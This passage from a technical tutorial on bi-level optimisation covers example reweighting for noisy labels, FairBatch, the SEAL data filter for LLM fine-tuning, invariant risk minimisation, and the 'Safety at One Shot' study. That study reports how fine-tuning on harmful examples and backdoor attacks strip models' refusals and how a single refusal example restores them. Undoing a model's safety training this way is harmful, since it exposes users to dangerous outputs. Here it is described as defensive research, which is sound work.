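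Ren and colleagues unroll a single training step instead of solving the inner problem. After a step of size α in a one-parameter model, the validation loss changes with wᵢ at a rate of −α times the slope of ℓᵢ times the slope of the validation loss. An example therefore gains weight if its slope has the same sign as the validation slope. With many parameters, the inner product of the two gradients replaces the product of slopes.

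At φ = 0, the three training losses have slopes of −1, −4 and 1, and the validation loss has a slope of −9. Multiplying each training slope by the validation slope gives 9, 36 and −9. Setting negative values to zero and scaling the rest to sum to one gives weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0, so the mislabelled point gets zero weight. The other two labels are both correct, and (2, 2) gets four times the weight of (1, 1) only because its loss has a steeper slope.

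The rule measures whether an example helps at the current step, which can differ from whether its label is right. If φ has overshot to 1.5, all the slopes are positive, and the same calculation gives weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The mislabelled point now has the largest weight because it lowers φ fastest.

The algorithm recomputes the weights for every batch of training data, so training takes about three times as long as usual. Ren and colleagues prove that if the steps are small enough and each one uses the whole validation set, the validation loss never rises and training approaches a stationary point of that loss. The theorem does not cover performance on new data.

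### Random weights did almost as well

Ren and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random wrong ones and gave the method 1,000 clean images. Test accuracy was 67.97% with ordinary training and 86.92% with learned example weights. But random weights reached 86.06% without using the clean images. To set them, the team drew a number from a normal distribution for each example in a batch, set negative values to zero and scaled the rest. Fine-tuning the randomly weighted network on the clean images raised its accuracy to 86.55%.

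Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 therefore did not depend on knowing which labels were wrong. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser, which stops the network from memorising wrong labels. Learned weights had a clearer advantage on CIFAR-100, where they reached 61.34% accuracy, against 58.54% for random weights followed by fine-tuning.

Random weights were much less effective when the errors had a pattern. A second test changed 40% of the labels to one "background" class, as happens when annotators overlook objects. With ten clean images per class, learned weights reached 86.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while random weights reached 69.51%. Stopping ordinary training early and fine-tuning on the clean images, a simpler method, again came close at 85.19%. On CIFAR-100, this method was further behind learned weights, at 55.22% against 59.30%.

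The validation set could be very small. On CIFAR-10, reducing it to 15 images in total lowered accuracy by only about two points, and using more than 100 did not improve accuracy further. Fine-tuning needed about 1,000 clean images to match reweighting. Reweighting is therefore most useful when trusted examples are scarce.

### Learning a rule instead of separate weights

A large loss can mean that a label is wrong or that a correct example belongs to a rare class. Older methods had to assume one or the other, giving such examples either less weight or more. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) uses the validation set to learn how an example's weight should depend on its loss. A small network with one hidden layer of 100 units takes the loss and returns a weight between 0 and 1. The outer problem then has about 300 variables, regardless of the number of training examples, which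 makes overfitting to the validation set less likely.

The learned weighting curve rose with the loss when some classes were rare and fell when labels were wrong. On Clothing1M, a dataset of a million shop photographs labelled from sellers' descriptions, it rose at first and then fell. With 7,000 clean images as the validation set, the method reached 73.72% accuracy on Clothing1M, compared with 68.94% for ordinary training and 73.47% for the best competing method.

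The table gives test accuracies from Shu and colleagues. Uniform noise changes labels to random classes, while flip noise changes them to a few particular classes. GLC uses the trusted examples to correct the loss for label errors. The flip-noise columns come from a smaller network, so they are not comparable with the others.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean labels | CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | CIFAR-10, 40% flip | CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | CIFAR-100, 40% flip |
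|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.60% | 68.07% | 70.77% | 51.11% | 43.01% |
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 95.65% | 80.47% | 74.07% | 52.49% | 46.37% |
| Ren and colleagues' method | 92.38% | 86.92% | 85.66% | 60.79% | 50.98% |
| GLC | 94.30% | 88.28% | 88.92% | 61.31% | 62.22% |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 94.52% | 89.27% | 87.54% | 67.73% | 58.64% |

Meta-Weight-Net did best under uniform noise, but GLC, which learns no example weights, did better under flip noise. When the labels were clean, the 2018 method lost 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and Meta-Weight-Net lost 1.1. The comparison has no random-weights baseline, although random weights had come within a point of the 2018 method under uniform noise on CIFAR-10.

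A rule that weights examples by loss alone gives a mislabelled example and a rare but correct one the same weight if their losses are equal. *CMW-Net* (2022) addresses this by making the weight depend on the class as well. More recently, researchers have used the bi-level formulation to choose fine-tuning data for language models.

### When weights stop mattering

Reweighting can work only if the weights change what the model learns. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs while making one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training. After 1,000 epochs, the share of test images classified as dogs was, for most weightings, indistinguishable from an unweighted network's. The effect of the weights also faded when they fine-tuned the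 language model BERT to recognise paraphrases.

A network that can classify every training example correctly can keep lowering the cross-entropy on all of them by making its outputs more extreme, so it does not have to fit some examples worse to fit others better. For a linear classifier on separable data, the boundary provably approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes. That boundary depends on where the points lie, not on how they are weighted, as long as every weight stays above zero.

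The bi-level formulation works poorly when training runs to completion and the trained model φ(w) barely changes with the example weights w. The implicit gradient is then nearly zero, so the outer problem gives little guidance on how to adjust the weights. Unrolling a single training step can still show a large effect, because the weights matter early in training, but longer training may erase it. A weight that stays at exactly zero avoids the problem because it removes the example from training.

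Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, restored part of the effect of weighting examples. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Shu and colleagues used L2 regularisation and trained for at most 60 epochs on the noisy labels, so their example weights could still have an effect, but its strength also depends on the regularisation and the length of training.

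Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain these findings theoretically and extend the explanation to weights that are themselves optimised. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the theory suggests that weights can still affect generalisation when training stops after a finite number of steps, both through the margin and through how well they match the training data to the target data.

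### Sampling groups to equalise errors

Fairness methods can use the same structure with far fewer outer variables. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FairBatch*, adjust how often training draws examples from each group of people. The outer loss is a gap between groups, and the researchers consider three definitions of fairness:

- equal opportunity, where people who should get a positive prediction are equally likely to get one in every group;
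- equalised odds, where this holds for people who should get a negative prediction too;
- demographic parity, where the share of positive predictions is the same in every group.

For equal opportunity with two groups, let L₀ and L₁ be the two groups' error rates among people whose correct label is positive. The outer problem minimises |L₀ − L₁| over λ, the probability of drawing a positive example from the first group. The total share of positive examples stays fixed, so drawing more positive examples from one group means drawing fewer from the other.

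Suppose positive examples make up 30% of the data, with 20% from men and 10% from women, and the model makes more errors on the women. After each epoch, FairBatch moves λ by a fixed step, perhaps to 19.5% for men and 10.5% for women. It needs only the sign of the hypergradient. Training more on a group lowers that group's error relative to the other's, so the sign is known without computing a Hessian. Roh and colleagues prove that λ converges to within one step of its best value under mild conditions, such as convex losses, but neural networks do not satisfy these conditions.

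Equalised odds involves two gaps and two sampling rates, so the exact hypergradient requires the inverse Hessian. FairBatch avoids computing this inverse by adjusting only the rate linked to the larger gap. With more than two groups, it compares each group only with the next in a list. With five groups, the first and last can therefore differ by eight percentage points even if each neighbouring pair differs by at most two.

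Roh and colleagues tested FairBatch on COMPAS (used to predict whether offenders will reoffend), AdultCensus (census records) and UTKFace (face photographs). They report that it at least matched earlier fairness methods in accuracy, fairness and running time. Fine-tuning with FairBatch also reduced the equalised-odds gap of two pre-trained image networks.

Improving fairness can reduce accuracy because the outer loss includes only the gap between the groups' error rates. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate for a group containing 90% of people and a 30% error rate for everyone else, which gives an overall error rate of 12%. A model with an 18% error rate for both groups has no gap but makes 50% more errors. A model with a 40% error rate for both groups would also have no gap. Only the inner problem, which still trains for accuracy, discourages such solutions.

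FairBatch also measures the gap on its training data. A network that classifies all of that data correctly has no training gap, even if it makes more errors on new members of one group. FairBatch's signal would therefore disappear for the same large networks where Byrd and Lipton found that weights lose their effect.

*Fair Bilevel Neural Network (FairBiNN)* (2024) uses a Stackelberg equilibrium to balance fairness and accuracy. This equilibrium may not be the best available trade-off. In Stackelberg's market, the leader and follower together earn three sixteenths of the fixed sum, while a monopoly would earn a quarter, so both could earn more by cooperating. Similarly, a model at a Stackelberg equilibrium might be both less fair and less accurate than another model, unless further conditions rule this out.

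### Choosing safe data for a language model

Companies that fine-tune language models for customers may receive data containing harmful answers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, rank the examples so that the company can discard the worst. Each example i has a score ωᵢ, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights σᵢ that sum to one. The bi-level problem is:

minimise over ω the average loss on safe examples at φ(ω), where φ(ω) minimises σ₁(ω)ℓ₁(φ) + σ₂(ω)ℓ₂(φ) + …

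The solver is a penalty method with two copies of the model. One copy, φ*, trains on the weighted fine-tuning data alone, and the other, φλ, trains on the safe data as well. If an example has a loss of 2.0 under φλ and 1.2 under φ*, learning from the safe data has made it harder to fit, which suggests that the two conflict. The algorithm lowers the example's score in proportion to the gap of 0.8. After training the scores, SEAL keeps a fixed share of the highest-ranked examples and fine-tunes on them in the usual way. The discarded examples have no influence, which avoids the problem of small positive weights.

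The main experiments leave out φ* to save memory. Shen and colleagues justify this by assuming that a large enough model could fit every example almost perfectly, so the loss under φ* would be close to zero. Without φ*, an example's score falls whenever its loss under φλ is high compared with the others. A high loss may mean the example is harmful or merely hard to predict.

### What SEAL gained

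The fine-tuning data combined 90,000 ordinary instructions and answers from a collection called SlimOrca with 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges, in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. SEAL kept 80% of the examples. The baselines were:

- a random 80% of the data;
- DSIR, which favours examples whose short word sequences resemble those in the safe data;
- SafeInstr, which adds safety examples amounting to 2–3% of the data.

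GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all the data. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model being tested, so 50% means no difference. HH tests helpfulness and harmlessness, HEx-PHI contains harmful requests, and SlimOrca measures usefulness on the intended task.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, HH | Llama-3-8B, HEx-PHI | Llama-3-8B, SlimOrca | Merlinite-7B, HH | Merlinite-7B, HEx-PHI | Merlinite-7B, SlimOrca |
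|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 50.78% | 56.31% | 50.80% | 60.00% | 49.97% | 55.00% |
| DSIR | 57.57% | 53.95% | 55.84% | 62.34% | 56.37% | 52.97% |
| SafeInstr | 57.97% | 64.49% | 54.22% | 64.38% | 62.85% | 53.59% |
| SEAL | 60.22% | 69.29% | 53.88% | 76.72% | 61.50% | 55.78% |
| SEAL and SafeInstr | 67.19% | 77.28% | 53.91% | 76.41% | 64.87% | 53.75% |

SEAL was clearly better than random selection on both safety tests for these two models, with little difference in usefulness. SafeInstr, which needs no bi-level optimisation, came close to SEAL on several measures and was slightly better than it on harmful requests to Merlinite. On the smaller Pythia-2.8B, random selection scored 55.51% on HEx-PHI and SEAL scored 54.51%, but SEAL was eight points better on each of the other two tests.

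These preference rates do not measure how often a model gave a harmful answer, because a model can win by refusing more carefully than the other. In one published comparison, both models declined to help with hacking, but the losing answer mentioned that online tutorials existed.

Scores learned with a small model also worked for a larger one. Shen and colleagues trained the selector on Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, or on Pythia-2.8B, and used it to choose data for Merlinite-7B. The table shows the gain in preference rate over fine-tuning on all the data. That fine-tuning took 16 hours. The safety figure is the average of HH and HEx-PHI.

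| Data kept | Safety gain | Usefulness gain | Selector training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL with Phi-3-mini, 80% | 19.1 points | 5.8 points | 20 hours | 13 hours |
| SEAL with Pythia, 80% | 15.7 points | 4.8 points | 14 hours | 13 hours |
| Random 80% | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | None | 13 hours |
| SEAL with Phi-3-mini, 20% | 14.2 points | 3.3 points | 20 hours | 3 hours |
| SEAL with Pythia, 20% | 14.5 points | 4.7 points | 14 hours | 3 hours |
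| Random 20% | 15.2 points | 2.9 points | None | 3 hours |

SEAL's selection was far safer than a random one when each kept 80% of the examples, but at 20% a random selection was just as safe and required no selector. This is probably because shorter fine-tuning on fewer unsafe examples does less damage. SEAL still had an advantage in usefulness at 20%, but it was at most 1.8 points.

### How much the safe set gives away

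The safe examples in these experiments were 112,000 other entries from SlimOrca, the source of all the harmless fine-tuning data. The selector could therefore succeed by recognising SlimOrca's style, without distinguishing safe answers from unsafe ones. Shen and colleagues print the three lowest-ranked examples for Llama-3. In one, a user asks how to train a dog to attack people, and the answer approves of the idea without explaining how. The other two are harmless, and one states that the European University Association has its headquarters in Brussels.

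SEAL helped much less when the training data contained no deliberately unsafe examples. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on ordinary instructions from OpenOrca, using Alpaca-cleaned as the safe set. Keeping 90% of the data with SEAL gave preference rates of 52.03% on HH and 52.58% on HEx-PHI, compared with 50.16% and 53.48% for a random 90%.

The penalty settings also raise doubts about how closely SEAL solves its bi-level problem. In the Llama-3 run, the share of the objective given to the fine-tuning data started at zero and rose by 0.03 per epoch for three epochs, which corresponds to a penalty weight λ of at most about 0.1. In the two-variable example from the start, a weight of 0.1 gives θ = 0.4 and an outer loss of 2.5, compared with 0.9 for the exact solution. These figures do not carry over directly because the losses have different scales, but such a low weight means that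 φλ trains mostly on the safe data.

Without φ*, SEAL as tested is therefore close to a simpler filter that trains a model on the safe data, then discards the fine-tuning examples on which that model has the highest loss. Shen and colleagues do not include this filter among their baselines. Comparing SEAL with it would most directly test whether the bi-level formulation contributes anything.

### Rewriting answers instead of discarding them

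Discarding an example because its answer is bad also discards the question. *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) keeps some of the questions and has the model write new answers as it trains. The outer problem still weights the questions by their effect on validation loss. If a question has several new answers, a softmax gives more weight to those with a lower loss under the current model. For example, two answers with losses of 1 and 2 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

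This favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability. Xiao and colleagues argue that such answers tend to agree with the validation data, because the model trains on that data at the same time. But if the model has already learned an undesirable behaviour, the weighting could reinforce it.

They also compare bi-level selection with direct mixing, which minimises a weighted sum of the fine-tuning and validation losses. They prove that selection achieves a lower validation loss whenever ρ, the share of the weight given to the fine-tuning loss, exceeds a/(a + b). Here a is how much the validation loss rises when the model fits only the fine-tuning data, and b is the lowest fine-tuning loss possible without raising the validation loss. For a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, selection achieves a lower validation loss if ρ is above 0.2. Below the threshold, the theorem does not guarantee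 that selection achieves a lower validation loss.

The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters fits every fine-tuning example perfectly. In the experiments, the losses on the selected data ranged from about 0.8 to 2.1, so the trained models were far from a perfect fit. Under the theorem's assumptions, the bi-level solution reaches the lowest validation loss the model can achieve, but training on the validation set alone would reach the same loss. Any advantage over that much simpler method must therefore appear on new data, which the theorem does not cover.

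For their safety experiments, Xiao and colleagues used SEAL's mixture of SlimOrca and unsafe exchanges. With Llama-3-8B and a validation set of safe SlimOrca data, the loss on held-out examples was 0.88 for direct mixing with ρ = 0.5, 0.85 for bi-level selection and 0.83 with new answers for 10% of the questions. Rewriting answers for the lowest-ranked 10% lowered it to 0.82. With human preference data as the validation set, the losses were 0.58, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.43, in the same order. The only other mixing ratio they tried was ρ = 1, which ignores the validation data, so direct mixing with a better-tuned ρ might have closed part of the gap.

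The loss on the selected fine-tuning data also fell, but this is weak evidence that the answers became safer, because a model tends to assign a low loss to text it wrote. The main safety results are losses and scores on general question-answering tests, and don't include a count of harmful answers. In the experiments on general data quality, writing one new answer for 10% of the questions raised training time for Llama-3-8B from 11.75 to 13.78 hours, and writing five raised it to 30.46 hours.

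### Repairing the model with one example

A company could also fine-tune on everything and repair the model afterwards, instead of finding the harmful examples first. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, found that a single safety example can be enough to repair the model. They trained each damaged model for ten epochs on a question about bypassing security checks, followed by a short refusal. The table gives the attack success rate before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and after the repair.

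| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair brought Mistral and Qwen slightly below their original rates, which were well above zero. It also worked after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples and after a backdoor attack. When the harmful examples were part of a dataset for writing database queries, Llama's score on that task went from 97.3% to 97.1% after the repair. The repair used ten examples for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least that many. For Llama-2-7B, it took about a minute of GPU time.

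Zhang, He and colleagues chose the example by solving another bi-level problem. The outer loss is low when the repaired model responds like the original model to harmful requests and like the fine-tuned model to ordinary tasks. But this selection seems to matter little, because someone who simply wrote a general refusal could have expected a similar result. On a damaged Llama-2-7B, three general refusals reduced attack success from 95.2% to between 0.0% and 0.3%. Refusals about specific topics reduced it less reliably, to between 0.6% and 16.4%.

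They attribute this to different refusals changing the model in much the same way. In the gradient for one safety example, 20 directions accounted for 86% to 95% of the squared size, depending on the model. These directions overlapped strongly with those from a whole set of safety examples. Adding more examples brought little extra safety and reduced performance on the intended task.

The result weakens the case for spending hours training a selector when the aim is only to restore refusals. Filtering still has a use, because a repaired model has trained on the harmful answers and may retain what it learned from them. The usefulness tests covered database queries, arithmetic, summaries and general knowledge, so they would probably miss a tendency to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

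Zhang, He and colleagues also do not test whether a few more harmful examples would undo the repair, the way a few poisoned images revived the backdoors that I-BAU had suppressed. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can at least apply the repair last. Someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it for a harmful purpose can skip the repair, so protection against such misuse has to be in the model before its release.

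## Learning features that hold across data sources

A model trained on correctly labelled examples can still learn to rely on features that do not hold in other data. If most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, a network can tell the animals apart by the background. It will then misclassify a cow standing on a beach. Filtering the data does not solve this, because no individual example is faulty.

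*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that training data often come from several sources, which it calls environments, such as different countries or cameras. Cows might stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, but they look like cows in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for features whose relationship to the label is the same in every environment, because such a relationship is more likely to hold in a new one.

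### A dataset where colour misleads

The standard test for IRM is Colored-MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from handwritten digits in three steps:

1. Label each image 0 if it shows a digit from 0 to 4, and 1 if it shows a digit from 5 to 9.
2. Flip a random 25% of the labels.
3. Colour each image red or green to match its label, but use the wrong colour for 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

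The digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Colour predicts it correctly 80% or 90% of the time in the training environments but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training on the pooled data produced a model with 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. A predictor that ignores colour can reach at most 75% accuracy.

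### One predictor for every environment

IRM splits the model into a feature extractor with weights θ and a predictor with weights φ, which turns the features into an answer. With ℓe for the average loss in environment e, the problem is:

minimise ℓ₁(θ, φ) + ℓ₂(θ, φ) + … over θ and φ, where φ minimises ℓe(θ, φ) in every training environment e

The outer problem is to learn the features. The inner problem requires a single predictor that is optimal in each environment separately, and for most features no such predictor exists. With only one environment, this requirement would add nothing to ordinary training.

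A simplified version of Colored-MNIST shows how this rules out colour. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce each image to two signals, shape and colour. Both signals and the label are either +1 or −1. The loss is half the squared error, so the best prediction is the average label among images with the same features.

If the features contain only colour, the best prediction for a colour that indicates +1 is 0.8 in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time and 0.6 in the one where it is right 80% of the time, so no single predictor is best in both. If the features contain only shape, the best prediction is 0.5 in both environments, so a shared predictor exists. Features that contain no information also allow a shared predictor, but the outer problem rules them out because their loss is higher.

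### Replacing the inner problem with a gradient

The exact problem is hard to solve because each environment adds its own inner problem. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose an approximation called IRMv1. It treats the whole network as the feature extractor and adds a dummy predictor, which multiplies the network's output by a number w fixed at 1. If w = 1 is the best multiplier in an environment, the slope of that environment's loss in w is zero. IRMv1 penalises any other slope:

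minimise over θ the sum over environments of ℓe(θ) + λ(slope of ℓe in w at w = 1)²

Suppose a network in the simplified dataset uses only colour and outputs 0.7 or −0.7. The slope is 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.07 in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time, so a larger multiplier would reduce the loss there, but it is +0.07 where colour is right 80% of the time, so that environment favours a smaller one. A network that uses only shape and outputs 0.5 or −0.5 has a slope of zero in both environments. Its summed loss is 0.75, compared with 0.51 for the colour network, but once λ exceeds about 25, the penalty gives the colour network the higher total.

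Arjovsky and colleagues first considered penalising the distance between the shared predictor and the best one for each environment. That penalty jumps at the solution they wanted, because as the features give less weight to colour, the best predictor compensates with an ever larger weight, until colour disappears from the features completely. The slope of each environment's loss at the shared predictor changes smoothly, which suits gradient methods.

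IRMv1 has a single level, so it needs no implicit gradient or unrolling, but it checks much less than the exact problem does. A zero slope means only that rescaling all the outputs together would not lower the loss. Another predictor might still do better, for instance by lowering some outputs and raising others.

On Colored-MNIST, IRMv1 reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment, almost 50 points more than ordinary training. However, Kamath and colleagues point out that the settings for IRMv1 came from a search that used accuracy in that environment, while those for ordinary training were arbitrary.

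### Averaging a predictor from each environment

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, bring back the second level. They build on *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), a method that trains one predictor per environment and combines their outputs. Their own method, BLOC-IRM, requires the predictors to agree. Each round has three steps:

1. Starting from a shared predictor φ, take one gradient step on each environment's loss to get a separate predictor for each environment.
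2. Average these predictors to get φ*.
3. Update the features θ to lower the sum of ℓe(θ, φ*) + γ‖∇φ ℓe(θ, φ*)‖², using unrolling to account for how φ* responds.

The penalty is necessary because an average of several predictors may not be the best predictor in any environment. Unlike IRMv1's penalty, it includes the gradient with respect to every weight of the predictor.

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues also ran a wider test in 19 environments, where the share of wrongly coloured images ranged from 5% to 95%. The table shows the average accuracy over these environments and the gap between the best and worst accuracy. IRMv0 uses the same penalty as BLOC-IRM but trains features and predictor together in a single-level problem.

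| Method | Average accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49.19% | 90.72 points |
| IRMv1, all data in one batch | 67.13% | 3.43 points |
| IRMv1, small batches | 68.33% | 2.04 points |
| IRMv0, small batches | 68.37% | 1.32 points |
| BLOC-IRM, small batches | 69.47% | 1.04 points |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.39% | 0.32 points |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 0 points |

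A model that used only colour would average 50% accuracy with a gap of 90 points, so ordinary training learned almost nothing besides colour. BLOC-IRM's accuracy is 5.5 points below the best possible and 3.9 points below that of a network given no colour information.

The tutorial by Zhang and colleagues presents BLOC-IRM's 1.14-point lead over IRMv1 as evidence for the bi-level formulation, but switching to smaller batches had already raised IRMv1's accuracy by 1.20 points. Accuracy also depends heavily on the penalty. When Zhang, Sharma and colleagues kept the two levels but used IRMv1's penalty, accuracy fell to 67.14%, below that of IRMv1. With penalties from two other methods, it was about 63%.

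With plain gradient descent, the inner problem reduces to one step on the average loss, because taking one step per environment from the same starting point and averaging the results gives the same update. This holds only approximately for the Colored-MNIST runs, which used the Adam optimiser, because Adam rescales each step. In both cases, one step is far too few to find the best predictor for each environment, so the invariance has to come mostly from the penalty.

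### Where the approximation fails

IRMv1 can select a predictor that uses colour even with unlimited data. Kamath and colleagues show this by changing the simplified dataset so that only 10% of labels are flipped, and the colour is wrong for 20% of images in one training set and 25% in the other. Shape is then a stronger signal than colour. The table gives the loss of each method's solution, with a very large λ for IRMv1.

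| Method | Training, 20% wrong colour | Training, 25% wrong colour | Test, 90% wrong colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRMv1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

IRMv1's solution outputs 0.96 when shape and colour both point to +1, and 0.29 when only shape does. Exact IRM outputs 0.8 in both cases. Multiplying all of IRMv1's outputs by the same number would not reduce the loss in either training environment, so the penalty is zero, even though the predictor depends on colour more than one from ordinary training does. Raising λ increases this dependence, because it moves the solution steadily from the ordinary one towards this one.

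Adding more environments that differ only in the share of wrongly coloured images does not help, because the zero-slope condition is linear in that share. A predictor that meets the condition for two different shares therefore meets it for all of them. IRMv1 finds the right solution only if the average share in training is between 29% and 71%, which is when the shape-based predictor has the lowest loss among the predictors that meet the condition.

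All three predictors in the table follow shape when the signals conflict, so they classify the same 90% of images correctly and differ only in confidence. In real networks, accuracy can suffer too. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues trained on the coloured digits with these settings and measured accuracies of 76.89% for IRMv1, 83.09% for ordinary training and 84.22% for BLOC-IRM. They attribute the improvement over IRMv1 to their penalty, which does not assume a linear predictor. In theory, this would matter only if the predictor were nonlinear, because Kamath and colleagues prove that if the features are unrestricted, a linear predictor with many weights allows exactly the same solutions as a single multiplier.

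The solver can also fail. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports test losses on two versions of Colored-MNIST. IRMv1 with an ordinary penalty had a loss of 0.69 on both, the same as a model that always gives each label a probability of 50%. An augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight on each violation during training, lowered the loss to 0.47 on one version but left it at 0.69 on the other. Training with a different invariance condition, MRI, and the same solver gave losses of 0.29 and 0.64, compared with 0.24 and 0.58 for a model that ignores colour by design.

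Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, show that IRM's penalty on squared slopes measures how much the loss varies as the predictor changes. They replace the squares with absolute values, a change also used to remove noise from images, and report competitive results on several benchmarks.

### Where the goal itself fails

Even when solved exactly, invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs data from enough environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study data with invariant features and environmental features, whose relationship to the label varies between environments. They assume unlimited data from each environment, and their first result also assumes that the observed data are a linear function of the features. Under these assumptions, and apart from degenerate cases, solving IRM exactly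 gives the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more environments than environmental features.

If there are at least as many environmental features as training environments, some combination of those features looks equally predictive in every environment. This is because the combination has to satisfy one equation per environment and has one unknown per feature. A predictor that includes it scores better under IRM's objective because its training loss is lower. If photographs have 100 environmental features, such as lighting and background, IRM needs 101 environments. Colored-MNIST, with one environmental feature and two training environments, is an unusually easy case by this count, although its images do not follow the linear model.

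Collecting more environments takes work because someone has to record where each example came from. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025), which continues Lai and Wang's approach, describes a method called ZIN that avoids this step. ZIN uses additional information about each example to learn how to divide the examples into environments while it learns the features.

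The environments also have to overlap, because IRM compares them only at feature values that occur in more than one environment. If one set of photographs comes from a desert and another from a forest, the features can encode the location. The predictor can then satisfy the inner problem by using a separate rule for each place, without any invariance.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a related result for nonlinear features. They construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features near the training data and uses them everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, it can match the best invariant predictor on all but about four in a million training inputs. In a test environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves almost exactly like a predictor trained the ordinary way. If the correlations reverse strongly enough there, it is wrong more than 95% of the time.

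This predictor has a tiny but generally nonzero penalty, so it violates the constraint in the exact problem. In that sense the failure comes from the approximation, although the difference could not be detected with any realistic amount of data. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, not that training finds one. Kamath and colleagues add that the example depends on environments that barely overlap. In Colored-MNIST, by contrast, every digit can appear in either colour in every environment.

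IRM can also pick the wrong invariant predictor. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features each have a stable relationship to the label, but no invariant predictor can use both. The loss is always 0.47 with the first feature and varies between about 0.455 and 0.50 with the second. If the second feature gives a lower loss overall in the training environments, exact IRM chooses it. The harm is small in this example, but more training environments of the same kind would not prevent it.

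The exact problem is sensitive to finite data because random variation makes every correlation differ slightly between environments. When Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point, for instance from 25% to 24.5%, the only solution left under the zero-slope condition was to predict zero for every image. Unlike a strict requirement, a penalty with a moderate λ tolerates small differences. The right λ depends on the amount of data, and there is no established rule for choosing it.

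### Ordinary training on realistic shifts

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who both worked on the original IRM paper, focus on how to choose λ and other settings in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They argue that a method for new environments is incomplete without a way to choose its settings, since nobody can tune a model on an environment they have not seen. Their test bed, DomainBed, compares nine algorithms on seven datasets under three selection rules. Carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best specialised methods on all seven datasets.

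Kamath and colleagues found the same difficulty on Colored-MNIST. Across random settings, IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training in the test environment. But the network with the best IRMv1 objective in training did notably worse in the test environment than always predicting zero.

DomainBed tests practical algorithms, so its results do not show whether exact IRM would have done better. Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested that ordinary training might do well on such datasets because people label pictures by looking at them, so the picture determines the label in much the same way everywhere. A network with enough data and capacity can learn that relationship without a special penalty. They expected invariance to help more when the label comes from something other than the picture, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray. Colored-MNIST is an artificial case of this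 kind, because the colour depends on the flipped label and so contains information about it that the digit does not.

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues compared the methods on three more realistic datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise smiling faces, and hair colour is the misleading feature. VLCS combines four photograph collections, and PACS contains paintings, cartoons, sketches and photographs. Each cell gives the average accuracy, followed by the gap in points between environments.

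| Method | CelebA | VLCS | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.38%, 10.73 | 63.23%, 12.39 | 69.95%, 14.32 |
| IRMv1 | 72.49%, 10.15 | 62.72%, 12.74 | 68.93%, 14.99 |
| BLOC-IRM | 73.35%, 8.79 | 63.62%, 11.55 | 70.31%, 14.73 |

IRMv1 was less accurate than ordinary training on VLCS and PACS. BLOC-IRM had the highest accuracy on CelebA, VLCS and PACS, but it beat ordinary training by only 0.97 points on CelebA and by less than 0.4 on the other two. Given ten runs, these differences are probably real, but they are much smaller than the 20-point difference on Colored-MNIST. On PACS, BLOC-IRM's gap between environments was slightly larger than ordinary training's.

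The VLCS and PACS averages are also weak evidence of performance in new environments. Training used different images from three of the four test environments, so only a quarter of each average measures performance on an unfamiliar source.

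## Setting how far fine-tuning may move a model

Invariant risk minimisation tries to learn stable features from a few labelled environments. A model pre-trained on millions of varied images may already have such features, and the problem is then to keep them while adapting the model to a new task. (Fine-tuning can also weaken a language model's safety training, which calls for other methods.)

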